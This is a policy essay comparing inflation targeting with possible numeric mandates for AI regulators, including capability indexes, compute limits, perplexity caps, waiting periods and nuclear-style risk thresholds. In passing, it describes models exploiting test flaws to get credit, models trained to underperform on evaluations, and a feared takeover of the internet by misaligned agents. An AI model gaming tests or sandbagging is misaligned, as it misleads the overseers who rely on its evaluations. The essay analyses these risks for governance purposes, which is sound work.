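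A single goal did not make inflation easier for Britain to control afterwards, either. Inflation had fallen to 1.7% in September 2024, according to Bailey's *Report to the Treasury Committee* (2026), before the rise that led to the open letters of 2025. City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns on AI* notes that the Bank is projected to miss its 2% target in most years of this decade.

### Did inflation targets lower inflation?

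In *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?*, Ball and Sheridan (2004) compared seven rich countries that adopted inflation targets in the 1990s with thirteen that did not. In the countries with targets, average inflation fell from 5.8% between 1985 and the start of targeting to 1.9% afterwards. In the others, it fell from 3.7% to a little under 2% over similar periods. The fall was 2.2 percentage points larger in the countries with targets.

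But those countries started with higher inflation. A country with unusually high inflation has often had some bad luck, and as that passes, its inflation tends to fall whatever its central bank does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Ball and Sheridan compare it to a baseball consultant who tells players to sleep beside their bats. Only the worst hitters are desperate enough to try it, and their averages improve, mostly because players seldom have two equally terrible seasons in a row.

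They corrected for this by estimating each country's fall in inflation from two things, its starting level and whether it adopted a target:

change in inflation = 1.12 − 0.78 × starting inflation − 0.55 × target

Ball and Sheridan compared countries with and without inflation targets. After they accounted for each country's starting inflation, the estimated benefit of targeting shrank from 2.2 percentage points to 0.55. An effect that large would turn up about 14% of the time if targeting did nothing. A country that began at 10% inflation could expect a fall of about 7.2 points with a target and 6.7 without one. Inflation fell from 10.2% to 1.9% in New Zealand, which had a target, and from 10.6% to 3.5% in Portugal, which did not. Ball and Sheridan also found no clear gains in the stability of inflation or output, and no reduction in long-term interest rates.

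Geraats, an economist at Cambridge, replied that tests of this kind are too weak "to distinguish an oasis from a mirage". The results partly support her. With only twenty countries, the estimate of 0.55 has a standard error of 0.35, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight harm to a benefit of more than a full point. Ball and Sheridan's failure to find a large effect therefore doesn't show that there is none.

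Eight of the thirteen countries in the control group, which had no inflation targets, later joined the euro. Before that, they tried to hold their exchange rates steady and meet the conditions for entry, which included low inflation. Germany and Switzerland had targets for the money supply. Because most of the control group had some other firm commitment, the study provides little evidence about what would have happened to a country with no commitment, or with several unranked goals.

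Later work has not settled the matter. Hippolyte Balima, Eric Kilama and René Tapsoba pooled 8,059 estimates from 113 studies in a meta-analysis first published in 2017. They found that journals preferred results that were statistically significant and favourable to inflation targeting. After correcting for that bias, they still found that targeting lowered average inflation and made economic growth steadier, but found no reliable effect on the volatility of inflation or the rate of growth. *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting* is more sceptical, arguing that the credit given to targeting "has run ahead of the evidence", partly because of regression to the mean.

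Inflation targets probably helped somewhat, particularly where inflation had been high, but many countries achieved low inflation without them. The studies also measure success mostly by inflation and growth, so they provide little evidence about problems that build up elsewhere.

### Stable prices and rising debt before 2008

British inflation stayed close to its target in the decade after 1997. Over roughly the same period, house prices about tripled and household debt rose from around 100% of disposable income to more than 150%. The CPI does not include the price of buying a house, and debt affects it only if the borrowers' spending pushes up other prices. Cheap imports were holding many of those prices down, so a committee that looked only at its inflation target had little reason to worry.

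In May 1997, the month in which the government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, ministers also announced that they would move its supervision of banks to a new body, the Financial Services Authority. There were respectable reasons for the split. A central bank that supervises lenders may keep interest rates low to protect them, and the failures of two banks, BCCI and Barings, had damaged the Bank of England's reputation as a supervisor. But after the split the Bank was responsible for the stability of the whole financial system and could not tell any bank to hold more capital. The Authority could, but it concentrated on individual firms. In September 2007 depositors queued outside branches of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that had relied on short-term borrowing in financial markets.

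In *Central bank independence*, a speech at Columbia University, Andrew Bailey (2026) accepts that financial stability suffered "relative neglect" in the years before the crisis, and says the crisis then brought a surge of interest in it. He also criticises a habit among commentators of treating financial stability as tangential to monetary policy.

Defenders of inflation targeting reply that it controlled inflation and that central banks lacked a separate instrument for restraining debt. The economist Jan Tinbergen showed in the 1950s that a government generally needs at least as many independent instruments as it has targets. Suppose inflation is 1.5%, which is below target, while mortgage lending is growing by 12% a year. The bank would need to lower its interest rate to raise inflation, but raise the rate to slow lending. If the interest rate is its only instrument, it cannot meet both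 goals, however its mandate is worded.

Sweden tested this argument. Its central bank, the Riksbank, raised its main rate from 0.25% in mid-2010 to 2% a year later. It kept rates higher than it otherwise would have, partly because it was concerned about household debt. Lars Svensson, a deputy governor, dissented repeatedly and left in 2013. Inflation fell to around zero, against a target of 2%, and unemployment stayed near 8%. The Riksbank had cut its rate to zero by October 2014.

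Svensson's case rested on comparing the unemployment that higher interest rates cause with the unemployment they prevent by making a financial crisis less likely. For example, if higher rates add half a point to unemployment for two years, and a crisis would add five points for two years, the higher rates have to cut the chance of a crisis by ten percentage points to break even. Svensson's estimates of the reduction were well below one point. Low inflation also kept existing debts larger relative to incomes, because incomes grew more slowly than borrowers had expected. He thought the financial regulator should restrain mortgage lending directly, as it had begun to do in 2010 by capping new mortgages at 85% of a home's value.

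The Riksbank's supporters answered that such estimates understate how slowly debt builds up and how much a crisis can cost. Sweden had no banking crisis in the following years, but this doesn't show which side was right, because nobody knows how likely one was. The argument for a separate instrument still looks stronger, since a limit on large mortgages affects the borrowers at risk, while a higher interest rate affects everyone.

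The missing-instrument explanation fits the United States less well. Before 2008 the Fed supervised many banks, and from 1994 it could restrict abusive mortgage lending, but it did not write broad rules under that power until the housing boom was over. It also had two goals, but neither concerned debt, and officials neglected the problem. An extra goal protects against neglect only if it covers the harm in question, and giving an agency a power does little good if its officials see no reason to use it.

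Britain later changed both the responsibilities and the instruments. In 2013 it returned bank supervision to the Bank of England and gave a new Financial Policy Committee the job of finding and reducing risks to the financial system as a whole. The committee can make banks hold more capital when lending is growing fast, and in 2014 it acted to limit the share of new mortgages worth more than 4.5 times the borrower's income. The separate Monetary Policy Committee kept its inflation target.

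The new committee has no equivalent of the 2% target. Bailey says no single number could capture financial stability, because it means the absence of trouble across many kinds of firm and market, and "success in the world of financial stability comes when nothing happens". A quiet year may mean that the committee prevented a crisis, that none was coming, or that one is still building. Wilkins (2026), a committee member speaking for herself in *Central Bank Independence*, adds that weaknesses can take years to surface, whereas a central bank gets new inflation figures all the time.

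The lack of a number also makes the objective harder to defend against pressure. Raising Bank Rate affects almost everybody a little, but a capital rule costs particular banks money, so they lobby against it. Bailey has noticed that the lobbying grows as the last crisis recedes, which is when regulators ought to be strengthening the system. The government's instructions can add to this pressure. In the *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025), the UK Chancellor called financial services central to the government's plans for growth, but also insisted that growth depends on stability.

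Bailey proposes to bring both of the Bank's objectives under one idea, the value of money. Price stability protects what a pound can buy, and financial stability ensures that a pound in one bank is worth the same as a pound in another. He leaves open whether this is enough, since a country could have sound deposits even though its banks had stopped lending.

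## Whether the pace of AI progress could serve as a target

Inflation was a suitable target because an independent office measured it, central banks had an instrument that affected it, and missing the target in either direction did harm. A legislature that wants to judge an AI regulator by a number needs one with similar properties. The pace of AI progress is an obvious candidate because many people who worry about AI worry mainly about how fast it is advancing.

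Four tests help to sort the possible measures. A measure passes the *measurement* test if someone other than the agency and the companies can measure it soon enough for the agency to act. It passes the *control* test if the agency's instruments can move it. It passes the *harm* test if it still tracks the harm once everyone knows it is a target. Measures often fail this test because people find ways to improve the number without improving the outcome, a problem economists call Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about the money supply in 1975. A target passes the *level* test if the legislature can defend the number it picks, and a floor passes only if falling short of it is also a harm.

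Inflation itself passes these tests only roughly, so a measure of AI progress only has to come reasonably close.

### A band for automation

The closest equivalent to inflation targeting would be a global central bank for AI. Governments would tell it to let AI take over between 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points of the world economy each year, and it would tighten or relax restrictions to stay within that band. The reasoning is that people have coped with each year's change so far, and that the danger comes from it getting bigger.

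Suppose AI does 2% of the world's work now. If its share doubled every year, it would pass half in under five years. Under the band, with the share rising by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points a year, reaching half would take 80 to 120 years.

The band would be hard to measure. No statistical office publishes the share of the economy that AI has automated, and it isn't clear how one would calculate it. If software does for $1 million a year the work that a thousand translators did for $50 million, AI has automated $50 million of the economy at the old price and $1 million at the new one. The band is only 0.2 points wide, so the choice of price could easily decide whether the agency had met its target. A defender can fairly answer that economic effects are harder to fake than test scores, because a company can train a model to do well on a test but can't easily fake its customers' payrolls.

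Control is more promising, at least within one country. A government could tax the commercial use of AI, which would slow adoption much as a higher interest rate slows borrowing. A world body would need most large economies to agree to the tax.

The band's worst problem is its weak link to harms other than job losses, which it follows fairly well. A model that helped someone build a biological weapon, for example, would add almost nothing to the economy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. That could happen before AI had automated much of the economy. A company could also keep its best model in-house and use it to design the next one, which would barely change the automated share.

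The level is hard to defend even for jobs. About 160 million people work in the United States, so if half a point of the economy meant half a percent of jobs, AI would displace around 800,000 workers a year. Some 60 million American jobs end each year for various reasons, so the ceiling looks very cautious, although the losses would hurt more if they fell on a few occupations. The floor is odder, because it would oblige a safety agency to promote automation in a year when businesses didn't want much of it.

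### A capability index

A capability index avoids some of these problems because it measures the models themselves. The narrow draft would have the regulator keep the best model's yearly gain between 6 and 10 points. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of roughly 16 points a year. At that pace, the gain would reach the 10-point limit in seven and a half months. To hold it to 8 points, the middle of the band, the regulator would have to halve the pace of progress across the whole frontier.

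Progress on the index also comes in jumps. Two of those 17 points came within two days. Suppose the gain stands at 9 points on the last Monday of the year, and on Wednesday a company releases a new model that raises it to 11. The regulator has now failed, though it would have passed had the year ended on Tuesday. The CPI doesn't jump like this because it averages a huge number of prices, whereas the frontier score is the highest score among a handful of models. A drafter could smooth the jumps by judging the agency on the average gain over three years, but then legislators would wait three years to learn whether it had failed.

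The target would not cover unreleased models. Epoch can score only the models that it or others can test, and companies use new models internally before they sell them. The newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes a large leap in OpenAI's underlying models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap to the company's next internal model. A ceiling on published scores would reward companies for not releasing such models. That would be a poor result, since much of the concern about speed is that companies will use their best models to build better ones.

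A law could reduce this problem by giving outside evaluators access to internal models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests that third parties run evaluations on internal models. It also suggests that the index include some private tests, which companies would find harder to train for. Whoever maintains an index can also drop tests as models reach top scores on them, much as statisticians replace items in the CPI's shopping basket.

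Companies could still game the index. Shopkeepers don't set prices to influence the CPI, but a company that faces a ceiling on its score has a reason to influence the score. It could concentrate on skills that the index leaves out, or train a model to do worse on the tests than it could. The index would also count a point gained through better mathematics the same as a point gained through better hacking.

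A legislature might defend a target of 6 to 10 points a year with Amodei's argument that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. Suppose the critical level is 16 points above today's best model. The industry would reach it in one year at the recent pace, in 1.6 years at 10 points a year, and in about 2.7 years at 6 points a year, so the target adds between 7 and 20 months. If the critical level is only 4 points away, the same target adds between 2 and 5 months. Nobody knows where the critical level is, or whether there is only one.

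In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a pause partly because of AI's benefits and partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. If he is right, very slow progress also does harm, which is a reason for the floor of 6. But a regulator can speed up progress only by lifting its own restrictions. It can't make researchers have good ideas or factories produce more chips. A fairer floor would require an agency that ended the year below 6 points to show that its restrictions weren't the cause.

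The "best AI model" in the narrow draft might also come from a company that an American or British regulator has no power over. The drafter could limit the target to domestic models, but then a regulator might meet it while foreign companies progressed rapidly. Lifland and colleagues argue that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. That is plausible while America leads, but it would become less so as the lead shrank.

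### Time horizons and training compute

METR publishes another well-known measure, the time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. A two-hour horizon is much easier to picture than an index score of 150, which would help a legislature explain the number it chose.

For now, time horizons fail the measurement test for the models that matter most. In June 2026 METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in a test and get credit without doing the task. Counting those attempts as failures gives a lower horizon than counting them as successes, and neither choice is obviously wrong if the aim is to find out what the model can do. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which would equal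 about a year and a half of progress if horizons doubled every four months. An agency with a ceiling of 24 hours could have met its target or missed it badly, depending on a scoring convention that most legislators would never have heard of.

Training compute, the number of calculations a company's chips perform to train a model, is much easier to measure. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that a training run of 10²⁷ calculations would take at least 200,000 specialised chips known as GPUs, compared with the around 500,000 OpenAI had in total at the start of 2025. An inspector with access to the data centres would almost certainly notice a run that large. The agency could also control compute directly by licensing large runs.

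Compute is an imperfect measure of progress because capability can rise without it. GPT-5 used less compute in pretraining than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch estimates cited by Transformer, yet it was the more capable model. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict a very large amount of text.) A regulator with a ceiling on pretraining compute would have recorded little progress in 2025, even though the most advanced models became more capable.

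This may have been temporary. Transformer attributes it to a shortage of chips and to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance, and Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to go back to larger runs. But the more efficient methods are a lasting problem for a target. A METR employee quoted in the newsletter post, speaking in a personal capacity, thinks more efficient use of compute accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration. If efficiency tripled every year, a fixed ceiling would allow the equivalent of nine times as much compute after two years. To hold capability steady, the agency would have to cut the ceiling by two-thirds each year and estimate the efficiency gains from research that companies keep secret.

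Compute works better as a trigger for other duties than as a target. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, which gives its developer extra obligations. A trigger only has to pick out roughly the right models for closer attention, so it can be useful despite errors that would make a target unworkable.

### Perplexity

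In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different common measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average penalty for being surprised:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability the model gave to each token that actually came next)

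N is the number of tokens in the test text. A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Assuming natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice between 2.7 equally likely options. At about 0.76, or 2.1 options, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He expects further transformative abilities at perplexity scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he has not set a first limit or a date.

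One large advantage of perplexity over a published index is that a developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before turning the model into a product. A limit on perplexity could therefore cover models that nobody outside the company has used. Ordinary tests also stop being useful within a few years, while researchers have been able to use perplexity since GPT-2.

Outsiders can't yet check the numbers. OpenAI measured its models on a snapshot of its own code, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that no figures from other companies are available. Microsoft's AI chief objects that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS. This is partly because companies divide text into tokens differently, which affects the average. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training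 perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. The third party would have to keep the set secret so that companies couldn't train on it.

Perplexity is less closely linked to harm than it appears from OpenAI's most striking numbers. The newsletter post points out that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously over that period, mostly because of what the company did after pretraining, such as teaching models to reason at length before they answer. A regulator with a perplexity target would have seen almost no progress. Pachocki himself lists this weakness. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably then build smarter systems despite the cap.

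Companies could also manipulate the score. Larsen and colleagues imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because it gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite on any test text that contains the letter, and it ranks as the least capable model. An auditor would spot that trick, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed how it divided text into tokens, or trained its model to predict several tokens at once, because the company might have good technical reasons for doing so.

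A yearly band would be especially awkward. No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because text is never entirely predictable, but nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that minimum. If he is right, a band that allowed the score to fall by, say, 0.03 a year would permit more progress each year without any change in the law.

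Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit with a reasonable third party to adjudicate it. They think developers could amend the standard as problems appeared, and that egregious gaming would probably come to light. That is a fair defence of a voluntary limit that developers can revise, but it is less persuasive for a statutory limit, which a legislature might take years to correct.

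### Waiting periods

A legislature could set a fixed level for something companies do instead of trying to measure progress. The equivalent in monetary policy would be a law that set Bank Rate at 4%. The central bank would always comply, but inflation could reach any level.

Anton Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) distinguishes between input limits, safety gates and speed limits. An input limit restricts a resource such as compute. A safety gate stops a company at some level of capability until its safeguards are good enough. A speed limit restricts the speed of development, however good the safeguards are.

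Amodei's outline for legislation includes a speed limit. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland and colleagues had earlier suggested a lag of perhaps nine months.

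If each model needs the help of the one before it, a waiting period limits the number of generations in a year to at most 365 divided by the length of the wait in days, even if training takes no time.

| Waiting period | Who proposed or adopted it | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic, voluntarily | 26 |
| 60–90 days | Amodei, for legislation | 4 to 6 |
| About 9 months | Lifland and colleagues | 1 |

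At today's pace, 14 days matters little, since it would add less than a tenth to a six-month development cycle. If cycles shrank to a month, it would add nearly half. The rule therefore has little effect while progress is fairly slow and restrains progress more as it accelerates, which is roughly what a speed limit should do.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is unimpressed by the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. Six 14-day waits would then total 84 days. According to The Straits Times, Amodei answers that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

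Using a model, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if Anthropic kept to it throughout. These are medians of very wide distributions. The 60-to-90-day estimate also assumes, generously, that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The delays may be so modest partly because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

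Evidence from Anthropic suggests a rough upper limit on how much any waiting period could slow AI progress at present. The Straits Times reports that METR found the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If the same were true across the frontier, a complete ban on using AI for this research would cut the pace from 16 index points a year to about 8. A waiting period only delays AI's help, so it would slow progress less than a ban, and it probably couldn't bring the pace within the narrow draft's band by itself. The upper limit would rise as AI took over more of the research.

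The rule also depends on how its terms are defined. It covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by improving its models in many small steps, none of them significant. An agency would then need a capability measure to decide which models had to wait, and the problems of the index would return in a milder form. The agency would also have to decide what counts as improving future models. Amodei points out that companies have for years used AI for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could check most of this, but they would still need the agency's definitions to do so.

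### Limits on research compute

Lifland and colleagues would rather restrict the compute that companies use for research. In one of their options, a company must devote at least 70% of its compute to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety work. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, including work on more capable models. Because an auditor can't easily tell safety research from capabilities research, the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. If it used that share to improve its models, its competitors could use the improvements too.

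They would have the government measure frontier capabilities, perhaps with Epoch's index, and adjust the percentages in response. This is quite close to how a central bank works. If the index were rising by 14 points a year and the agency wanted 8, it could raise the customers' share from 70% to 72% and leave 3% for other work. The agency would use the index as a guide, as the Bank of England uses its forecasts, so nobody would have to declare the agency a failure because one company released a good model. But an agency that merely consults the index is harder to hold to account than one that has to meet a numerical target.

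Amodei disagrees about the instrument. In September 2026 he suggested both limits on research compute and a power to block models that reach capability thresholds without matching safety and security. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he now prefers the thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a compute limit slows careful and careless companies equally.

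Lifland answers that, given the current state of risk assessment, decisions to block a model will involve contested judgement calls. He still wants the government to have that power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products. But he would rely first on compute limits, which an auditor can check by counting. The dispute is over whether a regulator can tell a safe model from an unsafe one well enough to act on it. If it can, thresholds will restrict only unsafe models, but otherwise companies will argue every case and may win many of them.

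All of these limits carry a risk that specialists call overhang. Researchers keep discovering better methods that the limit stops them from using. If the government relaxes the rule or a company breaks it, progress can suddenly speed up. Rivals may also steal the unused methods while the limit is in force. Larsen and colleagues reply that a limit is a mistake only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time did good, and that a government could lift the limit gradually. Anthropic's own delay illustrates a related weakness. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but research continued, and Lifland's model suggests that the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

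*People must remain in control of the future* (2026), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, calls for more general limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It gives no number, and Parekh observes that it also doesn't name an enforcer. To write such limits into law, a legislature would have to decide who compares AI systems with people, and at which tasks.

Setting an instrument in advance doesn't remove the need for a mandate. Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the waiting period substantially, and Lifland and colleagues would let the government change the compute shares. Officials need to know what they are trying to achieve when they lengthen the wait from 60 days to 120, or raise a compute share from 70% to 72%. Lifland and colleagues describe compute shares and capability limits as imperfect proxies for lower risk, and their ideal regime would cap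 the risk itself.

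## Setting a target for the level of AI risk

A legislature could cap risk directly by ordering the regulator to keep the probability of serious harm below a stated number, such as 1 in 10,000 a year. Regulators of nuclear plants and airliners have used such limits for decades. A risk limit passes the harm test almost by definition, because it is stated in terms of the harm itself. It does much less well on the measurement test, because nobody can observe a probability.

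### The American nuclear safety goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required American regulators to ensure "adequate protection" for the public but did not define the phrase. Until researchers produced a method in 1975, regulators had no way to estimate how likely a serious reactor accident was, so they relied on cautious designs with several layers of protection. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and official inquiries urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. Hossein Nourbakhsh traces what followed in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the NRC published in August 2025.

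In 1986 the NRC set two goals in words. A plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and its risk to society should be no worse than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The NRC then chose two numbers for judging whether reactors met the goals. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Later industry guidance translates these limits into annual risks of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

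Nobody could check the cancer limit by counting deaths. If 100,000 people live within ten miles of a plant, about 200 of them die of cancer each year anyway, and chance alone typically moves that total by about 14. A plant at the limit would add one death every five years. Stein (2022) argues in *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation* that this makes the health objectives unsuitable for a rule based on measured performance.

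Engineers therefore use substitute targets for events earlier in the chain of events. The best known is that severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. The NRC included a version of it in a trial policy in 1983, dropped it in 1986, and accepted it as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" in 1990. In 1997 its staff proposed a second target, that a large release of radioactivity before the neighbours could evacuate should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. If such a release killed one in twenty of the people within a mile, a plant at this second limit would just meet the goal for prompt deaths.

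The substitutes are easier to estimate because engineers can calculate them from the probabilities of separate failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators fail 1 time in 1,000, and its crew fails to restore power in time 1 time in 10. That sequence would damage the core once in 200,000 years. Engineers add up the frequencies of all the sequences they can think of, drawing on decades of records of how often generators and pumps fail.

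Risk assessments can still miss an accident sequence or misjudge one. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have had severe core damage (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). That is about 1 per 4,000 reactor-years, well above the benchmark of 1 per 10,000. The American record is harder to interpret, because even if the true rate were exactly 1 per 10,000, the roughly 5,000 American reactor-years would have had about a 40% chance of including at least one such accident.

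The Commission decided in 1990 that the estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. It uses the goals to judge its rules for reactors as a class, and the NRC repeated in a comment on a later draft rule that they are not for individual plants. For example, if a proposed safety requirement would cut the yearly chance of core damage by 1 in 10,000 or more, the staff treat the improvement as clearly substantial and then weigh its costs and benefits.

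Another of the NRC's substitutes worked less well. In its 1986 policy, the NRC suggested that a "large release" of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define the term. The staff spent years looking for a definition and gave up in 1993, after concluding that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent. A drafter who adds a proxy for convenience can make a mandate much stricter without meaning to.

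The 1986 policy statement had not changed when the NRC published its history, although the Commission had considered revising it, including to cover contaminated land. Many of the rules around it are changing. In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, an optional licensing route under which applicants propose their own risk measures and objectives, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The agency has since asked for comments on a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, which covers the measures it would accept. POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that another proposal, 553 pages long, would rewrite much of the ordinary licensing system, and that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to have a final version before the Commission around the end of 2026.

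### One in a billion flight hours

American aviation rules set a limit that looks stricter. Guidance issued in 1988 limited the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to 1 in a billion per flight hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). The Federal Aviation Administration replaced that guidance in 2024 and kept the figure.

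Regulators got the number by dividing up a larger allowance. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided that tenth equally among them. The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, and an aircraft that only just met it for all hundred would have a total risk of 1 in 10 million per flight hour.

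Engineers meet such a limit mainly through redundancy. If each of three independent systems has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is 1 in a billion. But if a single fault, such as a software error, disabled all three once in 10 million hours on average, the total risk would be about a hundred times the limit. The risk estimate is therefore reliable only if someone has looked for such shared faults.

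Applying the strictest limit also depends on someone having recognised the failure as catastrophic. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing had put unintended activation of their flight-control software in a less serious category because it assumed that pilots would quickly correct the problem. The strictest limit therefore did not apply to the failure that brought both aircraft down.

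### The British band

Britain's Health and Safety Executive developed a scheme with two risk limits for nuclear power stations, and other industries later adopted it. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable, and the operator normally need not reduce it further. Between the limits, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Koessler and colleagues found the same two numbers in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's 2020 principles. They were still the standard figures when a government taskforce under the economist John Fingleton reviewed nuclear regulation in 2025.

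In the middle zone, an operator can refuse a safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000. Over 40 years, the expected number of deaths is 0.4. A £1 million filter that halved the risk would save 0.2 lives, which is worth £400,000 if the regulator values each life at £2 million. The filter costs two and a half times the value of its benefit, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. A British operator might well have to install it anyway, because no law defines how large a multiple counts as "gross".

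The British risk band works differently from the band around an inflation target. A central bank succeeds when inflation is inside its band and fails when it is above or below. In the British scheme, an operator fails only above the upper limit, because risk cannot be too low, but it must still work to reduce risk inside the band. The widths of the bands also serve different purposes. The inflation band mostly allows for shocks and noise, while the hundredfold gap between the two risk limits leaves room to argue about whether reducing risk further is worth the cost.

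That argument can become long and expensive. In 1980 the NRC's advisers proposed a similar pair of limits for reactors, with a duty to make reasonable reductions. The NRC has long applied that duty to radiation doses, calling it ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), but in July 2026 it proposed to abolish the term. The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) quotes Nieh saying that the change would make the rules clearer without lowering safety standards. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, answered that the change would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money.

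A presidential order had directed the NRC to consider replacing the duty with fixed limits. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the agency rejected a pure go/no-go limit because the evidence did not establish a dose below which radiation was definitely safe. It proposed a "graded approach", which would still leave some judgement about doses below the legal limit. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 17 February 2027 as the date for the final rule.

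### What AI proposals would limit

Some advocates of strict AI regulation have proposed a federal agency with a mandate to keep American AI development below an agreed risk threshold. The agency would license the most advanced systems and could halt development in an emergency. The proposal leaves the number open. An illustrative draft, to compare with the narrow and broad ones, might fill the gap like this:

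> Keep the yearly probability that AI causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below 1 in 10,000.

Britain also has a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, but it applies to the death of one person living near a hazard. If everyone in Britain bore that risk, nearly 7,000 people would die each year. Regulators are usually much stricter about single events that kill 1,000 people. The British authority for the transport of dangerous substances considered a probability of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for such events. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable probability ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Those limits differ by a factor of 100,000, so a legislature that looks to other industries for a limit would still have to decide how strict to be.

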